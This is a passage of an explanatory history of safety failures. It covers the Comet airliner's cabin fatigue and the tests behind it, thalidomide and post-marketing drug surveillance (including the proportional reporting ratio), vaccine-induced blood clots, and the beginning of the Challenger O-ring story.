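A simple argument seems to support this belief. If a cabin holds at 2P, no part of it should carry more than half its breaking stress at P, and metal at that stress should last for a great many flights. The skin broke at about 65,000 psi, half of which is 32,500 psi. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi near the window corners, which was below that limit and so seemed consistent with the argument.

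But the 28,000 psi was an average over two or three inches of skin, and the peak at the edge of the opening was higher. The engineers did not try to calculate the peak because they knew of no method they considered reliable. They used the average to design test specimens and trusted the tests to expose any weakness. They did recognise that no test fully reproduces service conditions, and that judging the result requires calculation and experience.

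The assessors later listed how the test specimens differed from a real cabin. De Havilland had built two sections, 26 and 24 feet long, and closed their ends with stiff bulkheads. The windows that mattered were close to a bulkhead, which could have changed the stress around them. The firm also tested separate window panels, but mounted them on a stiff steel box. The assessors could not say whether these differences made the specimens stronger or weaker than a complete cabin.

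Lord Cohen concluded that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice for the time. Given what was then known, he did not fault the firm for relying on the 2P test rather than further calculation, or for making little use of strain gauges, which measure how much a surface stretches. But he also found that designers could make wider use of existing methods for calculating the stresses in a pressure cabin, and he recommended both those methods and more use of strain gauges.

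His verdict is fair as a judgment of blame, but it leaves open whether theory could have given a warning. After the accidents, Sir Arnold Hall, the director of the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, made a rough calculation from known solutions for openings in cylindrical shells. It supported a figure of over 40,000 psi for the peak stress. If the engineers had made the same calculation during the design, it would not have given them a trustworthy number for the life of the cabin, but it could have given them a reason to put strain gauges at the window corners.

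### The tests on the front section

The front section went through three series of loadings:

1. De Havilland first applied pressures between P and 2P about 30 times. (Another passage in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report counts two loadings to 2P and nearly twenty below it.)
2. It then applied slightly more than P 2,000 times. The aim was to show that the cabin was a sound pressure vessel, not to measure its fatigue life.
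3. From July 1953 it applied P about 16,000 more times, this time to find out how long the cabin would last.

The third series came about because opinion on fatigue was changing. Until about the middle of 1952, nobody concerned with the Comet had realised that a pressure cabin might need more protection against fatigue than the strength rules provided. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, then met the problem on a committee on Royal Air Force transport aircraft. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed that manufacturers load a cabin 15,000 times to 1¼P, with the extra quarter to allow for variation between cabins. It also suggested that door and window frames might need to be strong enough for 3P.

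In September 1953, after 18,000 loadings in all, the skin of the test section failed. A fatigue crack had grown from a small defect at the corner of a window.

The first sign of this failure mode came from a test, four months before the first of the two accidents. The engineers saw a crack at a window corner and identified it as fatigue, but they found the result reassuring. They wanted 10,000 flights from each aircraft, and in July no Comet had made more than about 800.

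The result was weaker evidence than it looked, because if lives can vary by a factor of nine, a section that lasts 18,000 loadings may be one of the strongest, and the weakest cabin built to the same drawings might last only 2,000. De Havilland had also loaded the section only to P, rather than to the 1¼P that the board was proposing. Withey calculates from later data on the Comet's alloy that cracks grow at a rate proportional to the fifth power of the stress. On that basis, each loading to 1¼P would have lengthened a crack about three times as much as a loading to P.

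### From Elba to Naples

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up at about 27,000 feet near the island of Elba, on about its 1,290th pressurised flight, killing 35 people. Its operator, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), took its Comets out of passenger service the next day. Another Comet had broken up in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953. An Indian court had blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of the aircraft, and Lord Cohen later saw no good reason to disagree.

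A committee under BOAC's Charles Abell set out to list everything that could have destroyed the aircraft. It considered flutter of the control surfaces, gusts, faults in the flying controls, fatigue of the wing, weak window panes and engine fires. Engineers modified the Comets to deal with these possibilities. They even fitted steel plate around the engines in case a turbine blade broke loose, though no blade in that type of engine had ever failed. The committee still thought fire was the most likely cause.

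It did not suspect fatigue of the cabin structure. Gusts bend a wing many times on each flight, whereas the cabin's load changes far less often, so wing fatigue seemed much more likely. Cracks had also just appeared in a Comet wing under test at Farnborough. De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin's life. Without that test result, cabin fatigue would at least have been harder to leave off the list.

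Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, wrote that the modifications were meant "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation for the accident but recommended that flights resume. The first Comet returned to passenger service on 23 March. On 8 April, G-ALYY broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

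Lord Cohen blamed nobody for the decision to resume flights, since airlines did not ground an aircraft type because of one unexplained accident. When a second Comet was lost at a similar point in its climb, the modifications allowed investigators to treat many of the causes on Abell's list as unlikely, which helped turn their attention to the cabin.

### The tank and the wreckage

On 18 April Hall decided to put a whole Comet through repeated loading. His team placed the cabin of the test aircraft, G-ALYU, inside a large tank and filled both together with water, so that the weight of the water inside would not strain the structure. Then they pumped extra water into the cabin to raise the pressure. They used water because it hardly compresses and so releases little energy when its container breaks. A cabin pumped up with air until it burst would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound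 bomb and destroyed the evidence. Hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts, and about every thousand simulated flights the team raised the pressure to 1⅓P as a proving test.

G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of another 1,830, the cabin tore open from the corner of a window-like escape hatch in its side. Algae in the water had discoloured the crack, showing that it had been open for several loadings before it suddenly spread.

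| Cabin | Highest recorded pressure | Pressurisations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | 2P | about 18,000 | Fatigue failure at a window corner |
| G-ALYU, Farnborough tank | 1⅓P | 3,060 | Burst from an escape-hatch corner |
| G-ALYP, Elba | 1⅓P | 1,290 | Burst at a window in the cabin roof |
| G-ALYY, Naples | 1⅓P | 900 | Broke up; very little wreckage recovered |

The tank did not reproduce some loads, such as engine vibration and the shocks of take-off and landing. P. B. Walker, Farnborough's head of structures, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service.

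Both accident aircraft had failed much earlier than that, which troubled Walter Tye, chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board. If 3,000 flights was a typical life, he argued, two cabins were unlikely to fail at around 1,000. Walker replied that the three lives differed by a factor of just over three, well within the factor of nine that engineers expected. Tye accepted that the tank test showed fatigue was possible, but he did not think it made fatigue probable unless investigators could rule out everything else.

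By the end of August the Royal Navy had recovered about 70% of G-ALYP, with the help of underwater television cameras. The wreckage showed the order in which the aircraft broke up, which the tank test could not. Pieces of the cabin wall had left paint and scratches on the wings, in a pattern that showed the wings were still whole when the cabin burst. The fire had started after the break-up. Cracks in all four engines were caused by the wing pitching violently nose-down while the engines were running.

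The investigators still had not found the part of the cabin that split first. They reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown pieces clear before the main wreckage fell, so those pieces should lie further back along the flight path, towards Rome. They had boats trawl the seabed there, and in August an Italian fishing boat brought up part of the cabin roof. It contained two windows that covered the aerials of a radio direction finder. The first fracture had passed through the corners of these windows, and specialists found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near one corner.

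The tank test had shown that a Comet cabin could fail by fatigue after a few thousand flights, and the wreckage from Elba showed that the cabin had burst first, at a fatigued corner. The Court accepted fatigue as the cause of that accident. The wreckage near Naples lay more than 500 fathoms down, too deep to recover, and the Court said only that the cause there was possibly the same.

### Why the test section outlasted the aircraft

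The front section had survived about six times as many loadings as G-ALYU and twenty times as many as G-ALYY, mainly because the 2P loadings had changed the metal at the window corners.

Farnborough later tested another Comet, G-ALYR, with pressure alone. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, published the results from a report written in 1960. Strain gauges near one window corner, extrapolated to the edge of the opening, gave a stress of 47,700 psi at P. The specification for the sheet guaranteed two strengths:

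- a proof strength of at least 20 tons per square inch (44,800 psi), the stress that leaves a permanent stretch of 0.1%;
- an ultimate strength of at least 26 tons per square inch (58,240 psi), the stress at which the sheet breaks.

(The Court's figure of 65,000 psi was presumably a typical strength, not the guaranteed minimum.) The metal at the edge of the window could therefore be close to stretching permanently on an ordinary flight.

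A stress of 47,700 psi at P implies 95,400 psi at 2P, far more than the sheet could bear, yet the front section had survived a test at 2P. De Havilland raised this objection at the inquiry against a similar measurement on G-ALYU. Farnborough had estimated 43,000 psi at P, which implied 86,000 psi at 2P, so the firm argued that the estimate must be wrong.

The assessors answered that aluminium alloy is ductile. Up to a certain stress it behaves like a spring and returns to its original length. Beyond that it stretches permanently, and the stress rises much more slowly as it stretches. At 2P the small areas at the corners stretched permanently, while the rest of the skin remained elastic. When the pressure fell, the surrounding skin returned to its original size, but the corners were now slightly too long for their space, so the skin held them in compression.

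A simplified calculation shows how much difference this can make. It assumes that the metal stretches freely once the stress reaches 50,000 psi, a round figure between the two guaranteed strengths. At 2P the corner stress stops at 50,000 psi. Releasing the pressure subtracts the full 95,400 psi, which leaves the corner with 45,400 psi of compression. The next loading to P adds 47,700 psi, which brings the stress to only 2,300 psi of tension.

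The aircraft in service had been through proving tests to 1⅓P, so their corners had yielded too, but much less. The same calculation gives them a compression of 13,600 psi and a peak of 34,100 psi on each flight. A crack grows when tension pulls it open, so repeated loading did far less damage to the metal in the front section. Real metal does not behave as simply as the calculation assumes, and the true difference was probably smaller.

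Yielding also undermines the argument for the 2P rule. In a brittle material, survival at 2P would show that no point carries more than half its breaking stress at P, but in a ductile material an overstressed corner can yield and survive. The resulting stretch was too small to see, so the cabin could appear undamaged at 2P even though the stress at its corners was high enough to cause fatigue at P. The 2P loading persuaded the engineers that the cabin was safe, and it also made the specimen unrepresentative of the cabins in service.

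The US Federal Aviation Administration's history, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, attributes the long test life largely to this change in the metal. The Court more cautiously called it at least a partial explanation. Other differences probably helped. The front section was tested without wing loads, and G-ALYR, also tested without them, lasted about twice as long before its first failure as G-ALYU had with them. If the lack of wing loads accounts for a factor of two, the earlier loadings, the bulkheads and chance together need to explain only another factor of three.

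Harper told the inquiry he had known that loading a structure heavily could lengthen its later life. He had judged the margin large enough for this not to matter. The section had survived more than twenty times as many loadings as any Comet had then undergone in flight, and Lord Cohen thought Harper's conclusion was reasonable at the time. But nobody had measured the size of the effect, so nobody knew how much of the margin was due to it.

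### Were square windows to blame?

The Comet's windows were rectangles with rounded corners, although the crashes are popularly blamed on square windows. On G-ALYR, the windows were 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with a corner radius of 3 inches. The larger escape hatches had a corner radius of 4 inches.

Atkinson and colleagues found fatigue cracks at 16 corners of G-ALYR's windows and hatches. Every crack began at a rivet hole in the skin near the corner rather than at the edge of the opening, where the stress from the window's shape was highest. The holes were countersunk, or widened towards the surface so that the rivet heads sat flush, which left a sharp edge in thin metal. The stress at the outer row of rivets was only about 20,000 psi, but a sharp-edged hole might triple that to 60,000 psi. The parts would also have rubbed against each other and damaged the surface.

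The crack that destroyed G-ALYP probably began in a similar way, at a countersunk bolt hole. The hole was in the roof, at a window for a radio aerial. Withey suggests that it already had a defect about 1.5 millimetres long from manufacture, based on a modern examination of a replica of the fracture surface. His crack-growth calculation gives the aircraft a life of 1,272 flights, and it actually made 1,290. So close a match must be partly luck, because if the rate of crack growth rises with the fifth power of the stress, a 1% error in the stress changes the predicted life by about 5%.

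The shape of the windows still mattered. Stresses at the corners were two or three times those elsewhere in the cabin, and about 20% higher at the window corners than at the rounder corners of the hatches. Without that high stress, the rivet holes would have been much less dangerous. The FAA account, which blames "squarish" windows, is right that stress concentrated at the corners, but it omits the rivet holes where the cracks started.

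The metallurgist A. J. Murphy told the inquiry that he saw little point in looking for the exact flaw that had set off the failure. At such a high general stress, any of several small flaws could have started a crack, and no manufacturer could remove them all. The better remedy was to lower the stress, which De Havilland proposed to do with thicker skin and redesigned windows. The Comet returned to airline service in 1958 as the Comet 4.

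### New rules for testing and design

In November 1954 the Air Registration Board announced that it would require at least two airframes of certain new types for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. A revised British rule of July 1956, quoted in the FAA account, required manufacturers to run their fatigue test on a whole cabin that had not already been through strength tests. The 1956 rule addressed two of the faults in de Havilland's test, which had used an incomplete specimen that earlier loading had changed.

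The accidents also changed how engineers designed airliners. The Comet followed the safe-life approach, in which designers estimate how long a structure will last without significant cracking and retire or replace it before then. According to *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016), the Comet and other cases showed that cracks could appear much earlier than analysis predicted. A safe life short enough to be reliable would have been uneconomic for many major parts.

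In the late 1950s airliner makers adopted fail-safe design. They still aimed for a long life without cracks, but if one part failed, the structure also had to stay strong enough until inspectors could find the damage. Designers usually achieved this by providing more than one path for the load. They can also add straps to a cabin to stop a running crack, but the Comet had none. According to calculations that Wanhill and colleagues cite, its skin could have tolerated a long, easily visible crack midway between the cutouts in its frames, but not one along the line of the cutouts.

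Fail-safe design is better suited to unanticipated failures because it does not require engineers to predict where a crack will start. But someone must find the crack in time, which would have been difficult on the Comet. Inspectors who knew where to look and had stripped off the paint first saw a crack at one of G-ALYR's windows after 5,248 loadings, when it was a fifth of an inch long. Only 794 loadings later, it was about to spread rapidly. Cracks in G-ALYU grew about four times as fast, so an airline might have had only about 200 flights to find one.

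The US Air Force learned about fatigue separately. It had accepted its B-47 bomber based on tests under steady loads, and in early 1958 it lost four B-47s to fatigue, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flying hours. The Air Force then began a programme of fatigue analysis and testing, but Wanhill and colleagues note that it did not yet adopt fail-safe design, which was already central to civil aircraft design.

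In 1969 an F-111, another American military aircraft, lost a wing because of a flaw in the metal that inspectors had missed. That accident led to damage-tolerant design, in which engineers assume that a new structure already contains flaws. They calculate or measure how fast a crack would grow from one, and schedule inspections often enough to catch it before it becomes dangerous. Damage tolerance also relies on assumptions about where and how cracks grow. In 1988 many small cracks in the skin joints of the ageing Boeing 737 flying as Aloha Airlines Flight 243 joined up, and part of the cabin tore away.

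## Thalidomide and the monitoring of medicines after sale, from 1957

Nobody can test a medicine on people the way engineers at Farnborough tested the Comet, by loading a whole aircraft until it burst. Drug companies try a medicine on animals and then on a limited number of patients, and most of the evidence about rare harms comes later, from ordinary use. Thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal put on sale in October 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Doctors did not identify the cause until 1961. The disaster led governments to require more testing before sale and to collect reports of harm afterwards.

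### From failed antibiotic to sleeping pill

Grünenthal's researchers first made thalidomide while trying to develop an antibiotic. It had no effect on bacteria, so the firm looked for other uses and found that it put about 60% of treated patients to sleep, according to *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018). Mice and rats survived very high doses. Grünenthal announced that the drug was completely safe and that even pregnant women could take it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug went on sale in 46 countries and became one of the world's best-selling medicines.

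Thalidomide did not make the mice and rats sleepy, which was a reason to doubt the animal results. Since the rodents did not show the drug's main effect on people, their lack of side effects was weak evidence that people would have none. Like de Havilland's test section, the rodents differed from the real thing in a way that made the product look safer.

The quality of the rest of the testing is still in dispute. Grünenthal maintains that its tests met the standards of the time. Vargesson notes that people still disagree about exactly which tests the firm ran and when it learned of the birth defects.

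### Nerve damage, then birth defects

The first signs of harm from thalidomide appeared after it went on sale, when some patients who took it for long periods developed peripheral neuritis, a nerve disorder that causes painful tingling in the hands and feet and can be permanent. A doctor, Leslie Florence, described cases in a letter to the British Medical Journal on 31 December 1960. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), European pharmacies were by then restricting the drug to prescription use because of the neuritis.

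Meanwhile, doctors in Germany were seeing more babies with phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are missing or very short and the hand or foot grows almost directly from the body. *Teratology* credits the German scientist Wiedemann with the first published warning, in September 1961. Two clinicians, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, then independently identified thalidomide as the cause. Distributors withdrew the drug in Britain that November and in most other countries by 1962, and the wave of birth defects ended.

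The timing of the harm helps to explain the delay. Vargesson gives the sensitive period as days 20 to 36 after fertilisation. One dose in that period could be enough to cause damage, but researchers think that exposure before or after it did none. A doctor who prescribed thalidomide only in late pregnancy would therefore have seen healthy babies. Damage became visible only at birth, nearly eight months after the dose, and by then a mother might have forgotten taking a few sleeping pills.

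Each of the defects can occur without thalidomide, but they rarely occur together, so a cluster of them stood out. Doctors also reported more miscarriages in those years, but miscarriage is common, and nobody knows how many the drug caused.

### Frances Kelsey's refusal

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. In recollections that the FDA later published, she says her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a beginner. A drug gained approval automatically if the agency did not object within 60 days.

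Kelsey and the chemist and pharmacologist reviewing the application with her all found problems. Many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports that Merrell submitted were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The pharmacologist questioned how much of the drug the animals had absorbed. If most of it never reached the blood, even a huge dose would do little harm and show little about safety. Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, noticed a claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes him as saying, "No other substance can make that claim." The application also contained no studies on pregnant animals, according to Hektoen International (2017).

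Merrell sent more material, and the FDA again found it inadequate. Early in 1961 Kelsey came across Florence's letter in the journal, and she thought nerve damage was a strange side effect for a simple sleeping pill. It was a different kind of harm from the birth defects, but Kelsey saw it as a reason for more caution.

The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* gives inadequate evidence as Kelsey's reason for refusing to approve thalidomide, though Vargesson writes that she was also concerned about its use in pregnancy. She did not have to predict the birth defects to see that nobody had shown the drug to be safe. Thalidomide did not go on sale in the United States at the time, although Merrell had already given samples to American doctors, as the law then allowed. The near miss helped bring about the 1962 Drug Amendments, which required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

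### Would better animal tests have caught it?

Tests on pregnant mice would probably not have revealed that thalidomide causes birth defects. According to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*, mice showed none of the typical defects even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 0.5 milligrams per kilogram can harm a human embryo. A safe dose for humans estimated directly from mice would have been at least 8,000 times too high.

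Other species are more sensitive, including rabbits and most of the monkeys and apes that researchers have tested, but even these do not react consistently. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* quotes a review of experiments done after 1961, in which thalidomide caused malformations "only occasionally". The experiments covered about 15 strains of mice, 10 of rats, 11 breeds of rabbit and 8 species of primate. The paper uses this to dispute the claim that animal testing could have prevented the disaster. The argument is convincing for rodents. Tests on pregnant rabbits might have given a warning, but in 1957 a company had no particular reason to choose rabbits.

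International guidelines now require companies to test for reproductive harm in two species, usually one rodent and one non-rodent. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, traces the rule to thalidomide and argues that researchers should choose the species according to how a drug works, not by convention. Researchers could not have done this for thalidomide until 2010 because they did not know enough about how it worked.

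### Cereblon and SALL4

Before 2010, a leading theory was that thalidomide stopped blood vessels from growing into the developing limbs. That year, Ito and colleagues found that the drug binds to a protein called cereblon. Cereblon is part of a complex that tags other proteins for the cell to destroy. With thalidomide attached, the complex tags proteins it would normally leave alone.

*Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* describes how, in 2018, two groups independently found that one of these proteins is SALL4, which controls genes needed for limbs to form. Earlier genetic evidence supports this finding, because people with an inherited fault in the SALL4 gene can have limb defects so similar to those caused by thalidomide that doctors have mistaken them for victims of the drug.

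The discovery also explained much of the difference between species. At one position in cereblon, humans have the amino acid valine, while mice have isoleucine, which prevents the drug from recruiting new proteins. When researchers gave mice the human amino acid at that position, the mice still produced offspring with normal limbs, because mouse SALL4 also differs from the human protein. The drug triggered the destruction of mouse SALL4 only when researchers altered it in five places and combined it with human cereblon. Donovan, An and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* that a change in either protein or both can make a species resistant.

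Some of the evidence doesn't fit, because chickens and zebrafish have the protective isoleucine but researchers have reported limb or fin defects in both. *Structural bases of IMiD selectivity that emerges by 5-hydroxythalidomide* lists two other proteins, PLZF and p63, that may also be involved. Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape proposed a more decisive experiment, giving the drug to pregnant mice that have human-like versions of both cereblon and SALL4.

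Clinicians stopped the harm 49 years before anyone identified cereblon and 57 years before the work on SALL4. Knowing the mechanism is still useful, because doctors now prescribe thalidomide and related drugs for leprosy and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and companies are designing new medicines that act through cereblon. Before anyone takes a new drug, chemists can check whether it destroys human SALL4.

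### From a doctor's report to a regulator's decision

Trials before sale are still small. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. By the rule of three, a harm that appears in none of 1,000 patients could still affect 3 in every 1,000. Regulators therefore keep watching after approval, which they call post-marketing surveillance. It has four stages:

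1. Doctors, patients and companies send in spontaneous reports of suspected side effects. They do not have to prove that the drug was responsible.
2. Analysts search the reports for signals. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* gives the World Health Organization's definition of a signal: information on a possible causal link between a drug and an adverse event that was previously unknown or poorly documented.
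3. Researchers try to confirm the signal. In a cohort study they compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not, often using medical or insurance records. In a randomised trial they decide by chance who receives it.
4. The regulator acts. *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab* lists the FDA's options as changing the label, restricting use, warning the public and, in rare cases, removing the drug from sale.

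### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts can't simply count reports, because a popular drug will collect more of them than an obscure one. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) instead asks whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Take an invented drug X and reports of liver failure:

| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 10 | b = 190 | 200 |
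| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (10/200) / (1,000/100,000) = 5

Liver failure accounts for 5% of the reports about drug X and 1% of those about other drugs, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses typical criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 with a 95% confidence interval above 1, and a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the data depart from what chance would produce) of at least 4. Drug X easily meets these criteria, with a lower confidence limit of 2.7 and a chi-squared value of about 30.

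The PRR formula counts reports, not patients, so a PRR of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. Suppose that drug X also causes a harmless rash and doctors send in 800 reports of it. Liver failure then makes up 10 of 1,000 reports, and the PRR falls to 1. The signal disappears even though the drug's risk to the liver has not changed.

### Under-reporting and common illnesses

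Many side effects never reach a regulator. A doctor may be too busy to report one, or may not suspect the drug. If doctors report one case in 20, ten reports represent 200 cases, but the regulator sees only the ten and usually doesn't know how many people took the drug. Spontaneous reports therefore cannot show how often a side effect occurs.

Uniform under-reporting does not affect the PRR. If doctors report only half of all events for drug X, a and b both halve and the ratio stays the same. But the PRR for an event can be too low if doctors report that event less often than others, which is likely when nobody has linked it to the drug. Publicity can have the opposite effect by prompting reports that doctors would not otherwise have sent.

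Side effects that are also common illnesses are especially hard to detect this way. Suppose drug X is responsible for eight of its 200 reports and the other 192 follow the usual pattern. If the eight are cases of liver failure, about two of the other 192 will also be liver failure, which gives the ten in the table. If the eight are instead heart attacks, and heart attacks make up 10% of reports for other drugs, about 19 of the other 192 will also be heart attacks, for a total of 27, or 13.5%. The PRR is then only 1.35, which is too low for a signal. In practice, doctors would probably report fewer than eight, since a doctor treating a 65-year-old with a heart attack has more obvious causes to consider than a drug. This made it harder to detect the heart attacks caused by the painkiller rofecoxib, whereas the allergy drug terfenadine caused an unusual heart rhythm that was easier to notice.

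Searching medical records does not rely on a doctor suspecting a medicine, but it has produced few discoveries so far. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019, and only 2.9% of them were based on epidemiological data. Most of those analyses followed up signals already found elsewhere. In a pilot study of British general practice records, researchers examined about 500 statistical signals and dismissed more than 400 during the first checks.

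### How often approved drugs prove to have new risks

Researchers who study medicines can start from a complete list of approvals instead of relying on famous disasters. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent label warning) and FDA safety communications. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

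The 123 events behind the 32% figure were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Usually the drug stayed on sale and doctors learned to use it more carefully, so the 32% is not a rate of disasters. It also excludes any harm that nobody has noticed yet.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, found a lower rate among newer drugs. Of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 (23%) had been subject to actions of the same three kinds by the end of 2024. Problems with the later drugs had had less time to emerge, so the five-year figures make a fairer comparison. The FDA took action within five years on 20.7% of drugs approved before a 2007 law strengthened its powers, and on 14.4% of those approved afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Among drugs with an action in those five years, the median time from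 approval to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, which may mean that the agency now finds or acts on problems sooner.

The rate of safety events depends heavily on how a study defines an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also counted new ordinary warnings on a drug's label, and found an action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%). A higher rate is to be expected for these drugs because the FDA approved them early, on limited evidence, but 33 of the 36 had received new ordinary warnings and only two had left the market for safety reasons.

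Withdrawing a drug because of a serious harm can take years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the first adverse reaction was reported a median of 4 years after launch and the first withdrawal came a median of 10 years after launch.

### Blood clots after COVID-19 vaccines, 2021

The response was much faster in 2021, when some people developed dangerous blood clots after receiving the AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Both vaccines use a modified adenovirus, a common cause of colds, to carry a gene into the body's cells. *Vaccine-Associated Autoimmunity* describes early reports from Norway, Germany and Britain. The patients were often young and previously healthy. They had low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form, and some had clots in the veins that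 drain the brain. Clots in unusual places together with low platelets are much rarer than ordinary clots, so doctors could recognise a pattern from relatively few cases.

Doctors also had a relevant theory. Heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, occasionally provokes antibodies against a protein called platelet factor 4 (PF4). The antibodies and PF4 form clusters that activate platelets, which causes clots and uses up the platelets. Laboratories tested the vaccine patients for antibodies to PF4 and found them, even though the reaction had occurred without heparin. Doctors could then diagnose the condition with an antibody test and treat it with infusions of antibodies from donors, together with a clot-preventing drug other than heparin. They named it vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis (VITT).

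For almost five years, it was unclear why a vaccine would provoke these antibodies. Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026), in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, traced them to an immune response against protein VII, which lies in the core of the adenovirus. Many people already have antibodies to adenoviruses from past infections. Vaccination makes the cells that produce those antibodies multiply, and small mutations arise in the antibody genes as the cells divide. Part of protein VII resembles part of PF4, and both carry a strong positive charge. In a few people, a mutation replaces a positively charged amino acid in the antibody with a negatively charged one, and the antibody then binds tightly to PF4.

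Wang and colleagues tested this by reversing the mutation. An antibody copied from a patient caused clots in 13 of 15 mice carrying human PF4. When they changed that single amino acid back, the antibody caused clots in only 3 of 12 mice and bound more strongly to the viral protein.

Inheritance also affects the risk. Of 100 patients, 99 carried one of two closely related variants of an antibody gene, compared with 20 to 60% of people in general, depending on ethnicity. This ethnic variation may explain why the disorder is rarer in Asia. Testing for the variants would not be a useful way to screen people before vaccination, because in some populations it would flag more than half of all people, nearly all of whom could have the vaccine safely. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that other factors contribute.

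Natural infection can cause the same disorder. *Human Adenovirus B3 Induced VITT* (Irsara, Benainouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-year-old boy who fell ill about a week after the first symptoms of a respiratory infection. His doctors first suspected a more ordinary platelet disorder, but a PF4 test on his second day in hospital led to the right diagnosis. His platelet count recovered within days of treatment, but the clots kept spreading and he needed a second course of donated antibodies. More than a year later he had no symptoms, although one clot remained.

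His antibodies had the same mutation as those of the vaccine patients. The relevant stretch of protein VII is 15 amino acids long, and the three adenoviruses known to cause the disorder differ at only two of those positions. Vaccine designers may be able to prevent the reaction by altering some of the other 13, but they cannot test whether a new design works in ordinary laboratory mice, which lack the human antibody gene. Wang and colleagues suggest breeding mice that carry it.

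## Challenger and the O-ring evidence, 1977–1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters that lifted the shuttle off the pad. Engineers had already identified both the part that would fail and the conditions that made it dangerous, and they argued against the launch the night before. By contrast, nobody suspected the Comet's cabin when the aircraft returned to service in 1954.

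By then, NASA and its contractor had been collecting evidence about the joint for more than eight years. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), known as the Rogers Commission report after the commission's chairman, William Rogers, describes that evidence and how people interpreted it.

### How the joint was meant to seal

Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, shipped each one as four cylindrical segments that workers stacked at the launch site. This left three "field joints" in each booster and six on each flight. At each joint, a tongue around the rim of one segment (the tang) fitted into a U-shaped channel around the rim of the next (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, lay one behind the other in grooves in the clevis. Putty on the inner side was meant to shield the rubber from the heat of the burning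 fuel.

The rings needed the pressure of ignition to seal properly:

1. The burning fuel raised the pressure in the booster to its full level in about six-tenths of a second.
2. The gas pushed on the putty, which compressed the air between the putty and the first, or primary, O-ring.
3. The air forced the ring across its groove and into the narrow gap between the metal surfaces, closing it.
4. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to close the gap behind it in the same way.

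Thiokol had adapted the joint design from the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. The Titan had only one O-ring in each joint, but the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted together so tightly that the ring was not expected to bear the main force of the gas. In the shuttle's joint, only putty lay between the rings and the gas. The second ring was supposed to make the joint safer than the Titan's, but making room for it required a longer tang, which bent more easily under pressure.

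### From joint rotation to eroded seals

In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a booster case's steel by filling the case with water and raising the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The steel passed, but instruments at one joint showed that the tang and clevis bent away from each other, whereas Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would bend together. The gap at the primary O-ring opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. This movement, which engineers called joint rotation, loosened the rings in the first moments after ignition, when they most needed to be tight.

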